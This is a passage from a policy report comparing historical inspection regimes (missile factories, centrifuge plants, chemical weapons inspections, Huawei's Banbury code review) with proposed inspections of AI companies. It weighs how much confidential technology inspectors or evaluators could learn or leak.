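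Separate teams are the easiest precaution to copy from accounting, but the studies suggest they are not enough if the teams share an office. Evaluators assigned to competing companies would also need separate workplaces and records, and probably separate managers. A global accounting firm can arrange this for an important client, but an organisation of METR's size would struggle to.

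## Arms-control inspections at sensitive sites

Rival governments have let inspectors examine missile factories, uranium enrichment plants and chemical works for decades. This is riskier than a company letting in an accounting firm, which it can dismiss or sue after a leak. A government can do little more than expel a hostile state's inspectors, and it has to assume that they have already reported what they learned. Governments mostly managed this risk by limiting what the inspectors needed to see, which was much easier for missiles than for chemicals.

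### Counting missiles at the factory gate

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. To check that production had stopped, each side could station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's factories. The Americans went to Votkinsk, near the Urals, where the Soviet Union had assembled the banned SS-20 missile. The Soviets went to Magna, Utah, where an American company had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II. Both inspection posts operated from 1988 to 2001.

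The inspectors watched the gates and had no access to the production lines. They measured departing vehicles and could check any that was large enough to hold a banned missile. These checks were not quite enough at Votkinsk, because the factory still made a permitted missile, the SS-25, whose first stage closely resembled that of the banned SS-20. The Americans could have a few of the sealed canisters opened each year, and they installed an X-ray machine to check the others. In 1990 the two governments disagreed about how the machine would operate and what its images would show. The inspectors only wanted to know which of the two missiles was in the canister, but an X-ray could also have revealed something about how the permitted missile was built.

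There is no well-known case of a missile design leaking through either post, and the inspectors had little chance to learn one. The closest equivalent for AI would be inspectors who count the chips entering and leaving a data centre. Unlike a missile, a copied model can leave over a cable rather than through the gate, so these inspectors would learn little about what the company was doing with the chips.

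### How inspectors got into the centrifuge halls

Uranium enrichment plants increase the share of uranium-235, the kind of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains less than 1%, power station fuel typically about 5%, and bomb material about 90%. Gas centrifuges raise the share by spinning uranium gas at very high speed, and plants link thousands of them into "cascades". The same machines can produce fuel or bomb material, depending on how the pipes inside the building connect them.

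The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, therefore wanted to see the pipes. The plants' owners worried that its inspectors would also learn how to build centrifuges. In *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, an interview published by the American national laboratory PNNL, a former IAEA official recalls that inspectors asked to enter the plant at Almelo in the Netherlands and were refused. He says that from outside they could not give any assurance that the plant was not diverting uranium or enriching it further. Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, found from released government papers that disagreements, particularly about access, delayed a standard inspection method for more than a decade.

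According to Menzel, in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, six countries with centrifuge technology began working on the problem with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, in November 1980. American researchers contributed to this Hexapartite Safeguards Project by studying inspection options for a plant planned at Portsmouth, Ohio. In *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) considered 290 combinations of instruments, locations and ways of operating the equipment, judged 84 practicable and reduced these to ten example strategies.

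The most intrusive of the ten options would have inspectors carry radiation detectors through the cascade halls between once a week and once a month. The least intrusive would have them take readings from the roof or through openings in the wall. Gordon and colleagues noted that frequent access to the hall floor would provide most of the information inspectors needed but could also expose the most technology, which is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

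Gordon and colleagues also considered keeping the inspectors out and having plant employees take the measurements with sealed instruments, but it was difficult to prove where an instrument had been. They rejected having an employee carry a camera around the plant, because the employee could easily misrepresent the location or the item being measured. An inspector at an AI company who asked an engineer there to run a search would have the same problem, since the engineer could run it on an incomplete copy of the records.

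The project reached its conclusion on 4 February 1983. It recommended "limited-frequency unannounced access", in which inspectors may enter the cascade halls a small number of times a year without warning. Durst, McGinnis and colleagues (2009), in *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities*, describe how this works:

1. The IAEA notifies the national authorities and typically asks to enter the hall within two hours. It does this 4 to 14 times a year, at times the country cannot predict.
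2. Inside, the inspectors look for unreported equipment that could feed uranium into the cascades or take it out.
3. They compare the pipework with reference photographs to see whether anyone has reconnected the cascades.
4. They measure radiation at the pipes and may wipe surfaces to collect traces of highly enriched uranium.
5. The photographs stay at the plant in an enclosure that the IAEA and the national authorities seal jointly.

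Inspectors do not need to see the rotors, bearings or other internal parts, which are the real secrets of a centrifuge. The radiation measurement also reveals very little. According to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*, the project wanted a "go/no-go" test, which only has to show whether enrichment is below 20%.

The two-hour delay works because a plant can cover a sensitive machine in that time but could not easily rebuild its pipework. An AI company could stop a training run or move files within minutes, so inspectors would have to arrive with less warning or rely on logs that the company could not alter.

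### What fewer visits cost

Limiting the number of visits protects the centrifuges but makes it easier to cheat. The IAEA aims to detect the production of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form within a month. If visits fall at random, the chance that at least one takes place in a given month is

1 − (11/12)ⁿ

where n is the number of visits a year. With 4 visits the chance is about 29%, and with 14 it is about 70%. Inspectors also check the uranium that enters and leaves the plant, so the cascade visits do not have to catch everything. But a plant operator willing to take a chance could get a lot done between visits. Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016), in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, calculated that a large commercial plant with one of its eight units converted to bomb material could produce 17 times the IAEA's 25-kilogram threshold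 in a month.

Goldston and colleagues recommend measuring enrichment continuously with instruments on the pipes that serve a whole unit, away from the individual cascades. These instruments could detect cheating faster with fewer inspections. But an operator could evade them by announcing that a unit was closed for maintenance. The scales that weigh the uranium would also be a poor independent check, because the IAEA would share them with the operator.

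New instruments can also make the exposure worse. Durst and colleagues describe a laser scanner that the IAEA uses to check that newer plants match their declared design. Its images capture intricate details of the equipment, far more than an inspector could record in a notebook, so the parties have to control where they keep the images.

The technology belonged to Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, which had developed their centrifuges jointly under a treaty. Walker found that the three countries struggled to agree on a common position. By late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors over Almelo. Secrets at AI companies often have several owners too. A developer's records may contain its chip supplier's designs or its customers' data, which the developer may not have the right to show to anyone.

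### A. Q. Khan and the centrifuge designs

By the time governments were arguing about what inspectors might learn at Almelo, an employee of a subcontractor had already obtained the designs. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, began work in May 1972 at FDO, a Dutch laboratory that worked for Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment consortium. Carnegie Endowment (2005) reports that he visited the Almelo plant within a week. He went there many times with his employers' consent, although he was not officially cleared to do so. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how*, security was relaxed enough for the centrifuge building to have a snack shop, and other workers did not find it unusual to see Khan walk through with a notebook.

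Khan later led Pakistan's enrichment programme, which used the stolen technology, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*. Pakistan then helped Iran build centrifuges, and the technology apparently also reached Libya and North Korea (Los Angeles Times' *Dutch Confirm Possible Spread of Arms Secrets*).

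How much Khan took is uncertain. According to the document archive Kernenergie in Nederland (2005), the Dutch government's published report said that its working group could not establish beyond doubt that he had deliberately taken or passed on secret data. The archive also holds an account of a January 2005 radio programme that quoted findings the government had withheld from parliament since 1979. According to those findings, Khan had been able to gather all the centrifuge knowledge at FDO, probably including a more modern design than people had assumed. A court convicted him, but the verdict was later overturned.

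It is also unclear when anyone first suspected Khan. *Part 1* (2021), a history on a non-proliferation website, says that concerns emerged in 1975 and that there were no grounds for suspicion before then. Carnegie Endowment says that Dutch intelligence began watching Khan soon after he started, because he kept asking about technical matters unrelated to his own projects. If so, the authorities had a warning and let him continue. Britain reacted publicly in June 1979, about four years after Khan had left, when a minister told Parliament that the three partner countries had discussed the allegations the week before and that the Dutch were investigating (Hansard (1979)).

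A security auditor could have caught this early by comparing the visitors' log at Almelo with the list of people cleared to enter. The IAEA's inspectors probably would not have caught it, because their job was to account for uranium, not check employees. Evaluators who only test AI models would miss this kind of problem for the same reason.

IAEA inspectors never had the access that Khan had. He worked with classified documents for about three years and could ask colleagues to explain them. So although Khan obtained the designs and no IAEA inspector is publicly known to have done so, this doesn't show that inspectors in general pose no danger. Whole-lab inspectors would have access much closer to Khan's than to that of IAEA inspectors.

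A secret can be worth keeping from inspectors even if one rival has already stolen it, because others may still lack it. The countries in the Hexapartite project knew by 1980 that Khan had probably taken the designs, but they still negotiated for two and a half years over how to protect them. One reason may be that Pakistan had the designs and other countries did not.

### Managed access at chemical plants

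The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has by far the longest record of inspections in private industry. Many ordinary chemicals can also be used to make weapons, so the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects commercial plants as well as military sites. Before the Covid pandemic, it carried out about 240 industry inspections a year, and by the early 2020s it had done more than 4,000. A routine visit to a commercial plant lasts one to four days, depending on the chemicals the plant handles.

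The treaty's system for protecting secrets during a visit is called managed access, which means that the inspected side can cover, remove or restrict sensitive items as long as it still answers the inspectors' question. The treaty sets out the procedure in most detail for "challenge inspections", which one country can demand if it suspects another of cheating:

1. The inspected country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. The two sides agree on a perimeter, and the team monitors the exits so that nobody can quietly remove evidence.
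2. The hosts brief the inspectors on the site and point out what they consider sensitive and unrelated to chemical weapons.
3. The hosts may remove papers from offices, cover equipment and displays, and log off computers. They can also limit the analysis of samples to chemicals relevant to the treaty.
4. They may ask the inspectors to choose only some of the buildings at random, or, in exceptional cases, let just one inspector into a particular area.
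5. If the hosts refuse full access, they have to make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that they are complying. The inspectors' report describes how much access they got.

Inspecting a random selection of buildings protects secrets but makes cheating easier to miss. If a site has 20 similar buildings and the inspectors choose five at random, they leave 15 unseen but have only a 25% chance of choosing the one where something illegal is going on. A cheat still runs a serious risk of being caught, because the hosts do not know in advance which five buildings to clean up.

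No country demanded a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. The strictest form of managed access has therefore had no real test between hostile governments, and the long record of inspections comes from routine visits that the plants expected.

### What happens if an inspector leaks

The treaty's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* also allows inspectors to ask only for information they need and forbids them to record anything unrelated that they happen to see. Photographs and plans that the OPCW needs only for inspecting one plant can stay locked up there. OPCW staff receive confidential information only if they need it for their work, and as far as possible in a form that does not identify the plant.

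Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that expire five years after they leave. The annex also forbids them to disclose secrets after their job ends and sets no time limit, so this duty outlasts the agreement. In practice, the duty is hard to enforce against a former inspector who works for a chemical company on another continent.

If a country alleges a breach of confidentiality, the OPCW's director-general must investigate promptly. He can discipline the person responsible and, in serious cases, waive the immunity that protects OPCW staff from prosecution. A special commission handles disputes that involve both a member state and the OPCW. But under the annex, the OPCW itself is not liable for breaches by its staff. A company whose valuable process was leaked this way could not recover its losses from the OPCW, whereas Consolidata could sue its auditor.

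In the best-known breach, an internal engineering assessment from the OPCW's inquiry into an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria, appeared online in 2019. The breach did not involve industrial secrets. An investigation concluded in 2020 that two former inspectors, who had disagreed with the inquiry's findings, had broken the confidentiality rules. An AI evaluator might similarly leak information because he thinks the public should know about a danger, rather than because a competitor has paid him. Letting evaluators publish their findings, as METR can, gives them less reason to leak.

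Outsiders have also tried to obtain the OPCW's files. In April 2018 the Dutch authorities caught Russian military intelligence officers who had parked a car containing equipment for hacking wireless networks beside its headquarters. Russia apparently wanted more information than it received as a member of the organisation and a participant in its inspections system.

No OPCW inspector is publicly known to have passed a company's process to a competitor. If every leak became public, 4,000 inspections without one would put the chance of a leak below about 0.08% per inspection, with 95% confidence. If only one leak in 100 became public, the same record would be compatible with a chance of up to 7.5% per inspection. The one-in-100 figure is an assumption, but a government that has stolen a process is unlikely to announce it.

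### What a sample can give away

Chemical sampling can expose a company's secrets even if inspectors look only for banned substances. Inspectors usually analyse samples with an instrument that separates a mixture and identifies its components. A complete analysis could reveal the product, its impurities and traces of the catalyst, from which a chemist might work out how the company makes the product.

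Before the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, American researchers tested whether samples taken near a plant could reveal confidential information. According to testimony during the Senate's debate in the 1990s, soil and water from around a rocket-propellant plant revealed details of the propellant and its production. The OPCW can reduce this risk by running its instrument in a "blinded" mode, in which the software compares the sample with a library of treaty-relevant chemicals and shows the inspector only the matches.

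This works because the treaty has a list of what to look for. An AI agreement could have a similar list if, for example, it banned training on a known set of dangerous data. A list of forbidden training methods would be much harder to write, and researchers would keep inventing new methods. Anyone who maintained the list would also have to know the methods on it.

Biological weapons were a harder case, and the negotiations over inspections failed. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections. From 1995, diplomats negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories and factories. Britain and several other countries ran practice visits at pharmaceutical and vaccine plants in the 1990s and reported that managed access could protect commercial secrets. In July 2001 the United States rejected the protocol, arguing that it would put national security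 and confidential business information at risk while doing little to catch violators.

Neither side had measured how much information would leak. The practice visits involved cooperative hosts and inspectors who had no reason to steal, so the visits could show that the procedures were workable but not that they would stop a hostile inspector. The American government based its fears on what an inspector might do.

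Biotechnology resembles AI more closely than missiles do in that an inspector could steal the product itself. A company may spend years developing a microbe that produces a drug efficiently, but anyone who gets a few living cells can grow more. Stolen model weights can likewise be copied, whereas an inspector who photographs a missile does not obtain a missile.

### Spying under the cover of inspection

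After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM had no intelligence service and relied on experts, equipment and information lent by governments. With help from some of those governments, it began intercepting Iraqi communications to learn how Iraq was hiding and moving material. The messages also contained information about Saddam Hussein's security, which was useful to anyone who wanted to overthrow him.

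In early 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM for its own spying. The inspectors' cameras at Iraqi factories sent pictures to Baghdad by radio, and in one reported method, American technicians hid equipment in the relay stations to pick up Iraqi military communications. UNSCOM's chairman denied knowing about this, and American officials said their intelligence work had supported the inspections.

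The inspections in Iraq are the clearest case of a government exploiting an inspection to learn things unrelated to the agreement. This became public only after the inspectors had left, through journalists rather than a procedure for reporting breaches. The inspections also achieved a great deal, including the destruction of large stocks of chemical weapons, which shows that a government can misuse inspections that are otherwise useful.

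The cameras were as "read-only" as the access proposed for whole-lab inspection, but the equipment around them could still be used to eavesdrop. Inspectors at an AI company might bring in servers, search software or monitoring devices. The company would need to be able to examine all of these, and the inspectors would need to be sure that the company had not tampered with them.

In December 1999 the UN decided to replace UNSCOM with a new body, whose inspectors were UN employees instead of staff on loan from governments. This reduced the inspectors' conflict of interest but did not rule out infiltration. Whole-lab inspection could adopt the same reform only if rivals no longer inspected each other.

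### Which AI rules resemble arms control

Arms-control inspectors mostly counted objects or measured materials, which would be enough to check some AI rules but not others.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10²². It would also ban clusters of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored sites, and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence.

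| Rule to check | Closest precedent | What an AI inspector would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are and how many there are | Missiles leaving Votkinsk | Buildings, chips and delivery records |
| How large a training run is | The 20% test at enrichment plants | Records of how the chips were used, which might be faked |
| Whether a company trained on forbidden data | Blinded analysis of chemical samples | The data, or a trustworthy search of it |
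| Whether researchers are working on forbidden methods | None of the inspections above | Code, experiments and conversations with staff |

The limit on small clusters shows how much an inspector can learn by counting chips. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them running continuously at half that speed would take about four years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations. An inspector who knew that a building contained only 16 chips could rule out a forbidden run there without seeing any code.

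It is harder to check what a large monitored site is being used for. Scher and colleagues would at first give inspectors ongoing physical access to the chips, because inspectors need to tell whether a company is training a new model or running an existing one. An enrichment inspector can get a yes-or-no answer from the radiation at a pipe, but no equally simple and proven measurement exists for a data centre, and a company could misreport what its chips were doing.

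To check compliance with the restrictions on research, Scher and colleagues suggest interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods. An interviewer could begin with harmless questions about who works on which project, but might then have to ask how a method works to decide whether it is forbidden. A plant can cover objects or lock them away during an inspection, but that would not protect the secret here, because the inspector needs to understand the method and will remember it after leaving.

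Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification under their agreement could leak sensitive information. They consider the risk worth taking because they believe that racing towards superintelligence could lead to human extinction.

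## Government reviews of companies' source code and processes

Government reviewers who read a company's source code have to learn something about how the product works, so they are more like AI inspectors than the people who counted missiles were.

Governments usually ask for these reviews before they buy a foreign product or allow it on their networks, because they fear that its maker has built in a back door, a hidden way to get access. A company that refuses may lose the market, so it can be under a lot of pressure to agree even to a voluntary review.

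### The Huawei centre in Banbury

The Chinese company Huawei makes equipment for telephone and internet networks, and British operators began buying a lot of it after 2004. To reassure the government, Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in 2010. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015*, Huawei owns and funds the centre, but the centre's first duty is to satisfy GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The reviewers are Huawei employees who need the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The managing director in 2015 had spent 40 years at GCHQ before he joined Huawei.

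A parliamentary committee was unhappy that Huawei employed its own inspectors and recommended in 2013 that GCHQ employ them instead. The UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013) rejected this, mainly because Huawei employees could get full access to the company's code and engineers. Huawei's confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers would have hindered outsiders. In 2020 the minister responsible, Oliver Dowden, gave another reason when he told a parliamentary committee that the centre was part of Huawei "to protect the intellectual property of Huawei", as quoted by Verdict.

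GCHQ got more control over the centre instead. It could already veto new staff through vetting, and the 2013 review recommended that it also lead the appointment of senior staff. A GCHQ executive chairs the oversight board, with a Huawei executive as deputy.

The centre takes strict precautions to protect the information its staff see. New recruits work under escort until they receive security clearance, which typically takes six months. The core work can only be done inside the secure building, so the pandemic lockdowns reduced it, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021). Board members may not copy or disclose information they receive without its owner's written consent.

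The reviewers do share their findings outside the building. When they discover a flaw, they normally tell the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, the affected network operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. If the flaw is nationally significant, they can withhold the full details from Huawei until Britain has protected its own networks. This happened in 2019, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020). For a while, a foreign intelligence agency knew more about a serious flaw in Huawei's equipment than Huawei did. Huawei had to trust GCHQ not to exploit the flaw, and there is no public evidence that GCHQ did.

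No leak of Huawei's trade secrets through the centre is publicly known either, but the centre's yearly audits probably would not have found one. Ernst & Young checked whether Huawei's headquarters could improperly influence the reviewers, and the terms of the 2020 audit excluded physical access to the building and access to its computer systems. The audits are therefore good evidence that the reviewers were independent, but not that they kept Huawei's secrets safe.

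The centre also had to confirm that the source code it examined matched the software that operators installed, which had been compiled into a form that computers can run but people cannot easily read. By the end of 2019, nine years after opening, it had confirmed this for eight versions of Huawei's products. Inspectors at an AI company would need to confirm that the code they were shown had produced the model, which would be much harder because repeating a large training run costs far more than compiling a program.

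### How Microsoft shows Windows to governments

In January 2003, Microsoft began offering governments "controlled access" to Windows source code (Microsoft, 2003). According to Route Fifty's *Microsoft to let national governments review source code* (2003), NATO and a Russian government communications agency were among the first to sign up, but countries under a US trade embargo, such as Cuba, could not join. More than 40 countries and international organisations now take part, represented by over 100 agencies (Microsoft's *Government Security Program*). They pay nothing, but according to Microsoft's *Program Overview*, they must be able to protect the company's intellectual property.

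Agencies can read Microsoft's code at a secure Microsoft facility, where they work for between a day and two weeks on a private network with eight computers. According to Microsoft's *Transparency Centers*, visitors may use their own analysis tools if Microsoft approves them. Agencies can also read selected code through a web portal, and Microsoft typically requires them to do so before they visit.

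The portal is read-only, like the access proposed for whole-lab inspection. This makes the code harder to copy, but an employee of a hostile agency could photograph the screen. The private network at the facility offers better protection, but it helps less if the same agency has already read much of the code from its own offices.

Governments reviewing Windows might want to find an unknown flaw that would let them into other countries' computers, even though most have no interest in building a competitor. Microsoft lists searching for vulnerabilities as one use of its portal. An intelligence agency that found such a flaw could be tempted to keep it secret instead of reporting it. The programme's rules can do little to prevent this, since a flaw may be small enough for a reviewer to remember.

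### Russia's review of ArcSight

This fear became a public controversy in 2017. The American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) had let a Russian defence agency examine the source code of ArcSight, a program that warns analysts of possible attacks on their computers. The US military relied on the same program. Reuters' *HP Enterprise Let Russia Scrutinize Cyberdefense System Used by Pentagon* (2017) revealed the review, using Russian records and interviews. According to iTnews' *HPE allowed Russia to review ArcSight source code*, a company spokeswoman confirmed that HPE needed the review to get a certificate for sales to Russia's public sector.

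Echelon, a company with ties to the Russian military, reviewed HPE's software on behalf of the defence agency FSTEC (Computing's *HPE allowed Russia to inspect software used by US military*). The review's official purpose was much the same as Britain's at Banbury. *Source Code Review for Thee... But Not For Me* (Rosenzweig, 2017) calls this purpose "reasonable-sounding", at least nominally.

Critics feared that Russia would find a flaw in ArcSight and use it against the Pentagon. The Register's *HPE coughed up source code for Pentagon's IT defenses to ... Russia* (2017) reports that the program helped protect SIPRNet, a network for classified American communications. An attacker who knew how to disable ArcSight might get into such a network without setting off an alarm. But no attack using knowledge from the review is publicly known.

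HPE said that all testing took place at sites it controlled, supervised by its own specialists, and that the review found "no backdoor vulnerabilities" (Silicon's *HPE Allowed Russian Military To Review Code Of Pentagon Security Tool*). If the testing was supervised this way, the reviewers would have found it hard to take the code away, but they could still have remembered an ordinary programming mistake, which can be as useful to an attacker as a back door. According to The Register, the reviewers had promised to tell ArcSight about any flaws, but HPE had no way to know whether they reported everything they found.

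Other companies decided that the Russian market was not worth the risk. The American security company Symantec stopped accepting such reviews because it thought one of the testing laboratories was not independent enough of the Russian government. iTnews reported that ArcSight's next owner was also less cooperative than HPE.

HPE stood to gain the Russian sales, but much of the risk fell on the US military. An AI company that accepted foreign inspectors in exchange for market access could also put others at risk. For example, the inspectors might learn how to get around a safeguard in a model that governments or hospitals use. The company's consent is therefore not enough to show that an inspection is safe.

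### Experts on Chinese licensing panels

Foreign companies often need licences or other official approval to do business in China. In March 2018 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) concluded that Chinese authorities used these approval procedures, together with limits on foreign ownership, to pressure American companies into handing over technology. A company applying for approval may have to explain a product or process to a panel of experts. If one of the experts works for or advises a competitor, that competitor can learn the company's secrets through the review.

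USTR described this danger again in an update later that year, citing a *Wall Street Journal* article about attempts to obtain technology from companies including DuPont, General Electric and the chipmakers AMD and Micron. FreightWaves' *USTR: China hasn't stopped unfair actions* lists the alleged tactics, which included pressure on joint-venture partners, visits by antitrust investigators and regulatory panels filled with experts who "may pass secrets to Chinese competitors".

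A panel member who advises a competitor has both the opportunity and a motive to pass on a secret, but that does not prove that he did. Proving a leak would require tracing a particular secret from an application to a competitor and ruling out other routes, such as a joint-venture partner, a former employee or a hacker. In China, a company could easily be exposed to several of these at once.

Much of the companies' testimony is also anonymous, because a company that complains publicly may need another licence from the same officials. Outsiders therefore cannot check the details or ask the accused expert for his account. A company may blame a panel for a secret it lost another way, or describe a transfer as forced when it had agreed to it as part of a profitable deal. But fear of retaliation probably also keeps some companies from reporting real leaks, so the complaints could understate the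 number of leaks as well as overstate it.

China's commerce ministry rejected the investigation as "irresponsible" and "not objective". USTR had an interest in the outcome, since its findings were the basis for American tariffs. But many foreign companies and other trading partners shared its concerns about forced technology transfer, according to IR Global's *New Report Claims China Has Not Altered Practices Targeted by Section 301*. This makes it less likely that the Americans invented the problem, but it doesn't show how often the panels were to blame.

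According to the law firm King & Spalding, USTR estimated the damage at $50 billion or more a year, but that figure covers all the practices USTR objected to, including the rules on joint ventures. Nobody has published a separate estimate for expert panels.

### Who chooses the reviewer, and who can say no

The reviews differ in how much control the company keeps. Whole-lab inspection is included in the table for comparison.

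| Review | Who chooses the reviewers? | Do they have ties to a rival? | Can material leave the room? | Can the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei centre | Huawei employs them; GCHQ vets them and leads senior appointments | None reported with competitors, but many with British intelligence | Core work stays in the building; findings go to the government and operators | Yes, but it could lose British customers |
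| Microsoft's programme | The agencies, after Microsoft has admitted them | Some may work for governments that spy on Microsoft's customers | Code is read-only, but agencies can view some of it remotely | Yes |
| ArcSight | The Russian authorities | Yes, with the Russian military | HPE says it supervised all testing at its own sites | Yes, but it could not sell to Russia's public sector |
| Chinese panels | The Chinese authorities | Allegedly, with competitors | Yes, if the company has to submit documents | Only by giving up the approval |
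| Whole-lab inspection (proposed) | The rival government | Yes, they work for it | Read-only access, but inspectors can remember and report | Only by breaking the agreement |

The most serious allegations of leaks to competitors come from China, where companies have the least control. But the Chinese panels differ from the other reviews on nearly every point, so we can't tell whether the lack of control or some other difference matters most. A leak from a supervised review could also have gone unnoticed.

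Reviewers' ties to a rival still seem likely to matter more than rules about the review room. HPE could lock up the code, and Microsoft can switch off an agency's access to the portal, but neither can control what a reviewer says at home. AI companies have so far chosen their own evaluators and negotiated over conflicts of interest. They could not do that if a rival government appointed the inspectors.

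An AI company could also follow the model of Huawei's centre at Banbury and employ the inspectors itself, while a foreign government vetted them and directed their work. The secrets would stay with the company's own employees, but some of those employees might be loyal to the rival government that had cleared them. The British government could trust the reviewers at Banbury because they were effectively its own people. The Chinese government would want the same assurance about inspectors at OpenAI, and the American government would be unlikely to accept that.

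### Whether the products became more secure

The Huawei centre provides by far the best public evidence on whether reviews improve security. Its staff found many flaws, including serious ones in equipment that connects homes and businesses to the network. Huawei's first attempt to fix the serious flaws introduced another major one, and the NCSC made the company rewrite the code. By the end of 2020, Huawei had fixed all of these, along with every other vulnerability that the centre had reported that year and expected to be fixed by then.

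Replacing an outdated operating system took longer. Huawei and the operators did not begin to deal with it in the networks for 18 months. They had updated or replaced 17% of the affected circuit boards by the end of 2019 and another 35% by the end of 2020. A further 23% had reached the end of their supported life, which left 25% still to fix.

The board nevertheless found "no overall improvement" in the quality of Huawei's software engineering and security in 2020. A company can repair every reported flaw without improving overall if its programmers keep introducing new ones. Suppose its products contain 500 flaws, and reviewers find a fifth of them each year. If the company fixes those 100 but its programmers introduce 100 more, it will still have 500. If better programming halved the number of new flaws, the total would eventually settle at 250. An inspector at an AI company would likewise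 achieve more by getting the company to change how it grants access to its servers than by repeatedly finding individual employees with too much access.

Huawei's repairs also depended on pressure from outside. British operators were important customers, and the NCSC could demand changes, much as a regulator can.

There has been little public evidence since. The board's annual reports stopped appearing after 2021 (City AM, *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*), and the government has since closed it (TelcoTitans, *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*). For Microsoft and ArcSight, there is no public count of flaws that government reviewers reported and the companies then fixed.

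Even at Banbury, the reviewers were trying to protect British networks, not Huawei's trade secrets. Fixing a base station makes a telephone network harder to attack, but it does not stop an engineer in Shenzhen from copying the design. The Huawei reports are therefore evidence that inspectors who can read the code find weaknesses and that a company under pressure will fix them, but they contain no estimate of how much theft an inspection would prevent.

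## Tests of inspection methods that hide the secret

A government reviewer who reads a company's source code can remember parts of it afterwards, even if the room is secure. Several methods aim to prevent this by letting inspectors get an answer without seeing the code, data or model behind it. Researchers have tested a few of these methods on AI models on a small scale. The ones designed for rival states are mostly still proposals.

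### What each kind of access gives away

How much a company needs to hide depends on what its inspectors need to see. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rated the risks of giving outside evaluators different kinds of access. They held three workshops and drew on 39 experts in all. The table shows their ratings for the three risks that matter most for confidential technology. A dash means they gave no rating.

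| What the evaluator can do or see | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions and read the answers | Medium | Low | Low |
| Read the weights and other internals | High | Medium | High |
| Change the weights | Medium | – | Medium |
| Training data and methods | – | High | High |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium |

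A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, not that such attacks happen often. Even asking the model plain questions is rated medium for theft, because Hurel and colleagues count distillation as theft. The rating rises to high when an evaluator can read the weights, because a thief with that access could copy the model exactly. For know-how, the most dangerous access is to the training data and methods, because they show how to build the model.

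Hurel and colleagues rate permission to change the weights as the riskiest kind of access overall, but mainly because an attacker could use it to remove safeguards or plant a back door. They call all their ratings indicative. Google supported the project, and AI companies have an interest in portraying deep access as dangerous. On the other hand, the ratings cover only independent evaluators and evaluation companies. They would probably be higher for inspectors from a rival government.

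### Secure rooms and slow connections

The simplest precaution is a secure room on the company's premises. Inspectors leave their phones outside, work on the company's computers and take out only notes that the company has checked. Microsoft's code-reading facilities work much like this, as did OpenAI's escorted visits for evaluators. Such a room protects large files better than it protects methods that an inspector can remember.

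A company can also limit how much data leaves the system that holds the secret. Take a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes. The file is 2 terabytes, or 2,000 gigabytes. If the company's equipment lets out no more than 10 gigabytes a day, copying the file takes

2,000 ÷ 10 = 200 days

A thief could cut the file to 500 gigabytes and the transfer time to 50 days by storing each parameter in half a byte instead of two, though this compression would somewhat reduce the model's quality. The limit therefore gives the company more time to notice a theft, but this helps only if someone is monitoring for one. Linwei Ding's main uploads from Google, for example, lasted 346 days.

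The same limit does not protect a training method that fits on one page. A page of text takes up about 3 kilobytes, so more than three million pages could leave every day. If the company made the limit a thousand times stricter, copying the uncompressed weights would take almost 550 years, but a thief could still send out more than 3,000 pages a day. An inspector could also memorise the page.

A model that serves customers has to send them its answers, so a strict limit on outgoing data suits servers that store weights or run internal tests better than those that serve the public.

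### Why evaluators have secrets too

A company that supervises inspectors in its own secure room can see exactly what they are testing. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that this makes the results less trustworthy, and that an evaluation has to protect both sides' secrets. They write P for what a party wants to keep private and R for what it needs from the other party. With M for the model's owner and E for the evaluator, there is a mutual privacy problem when

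P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

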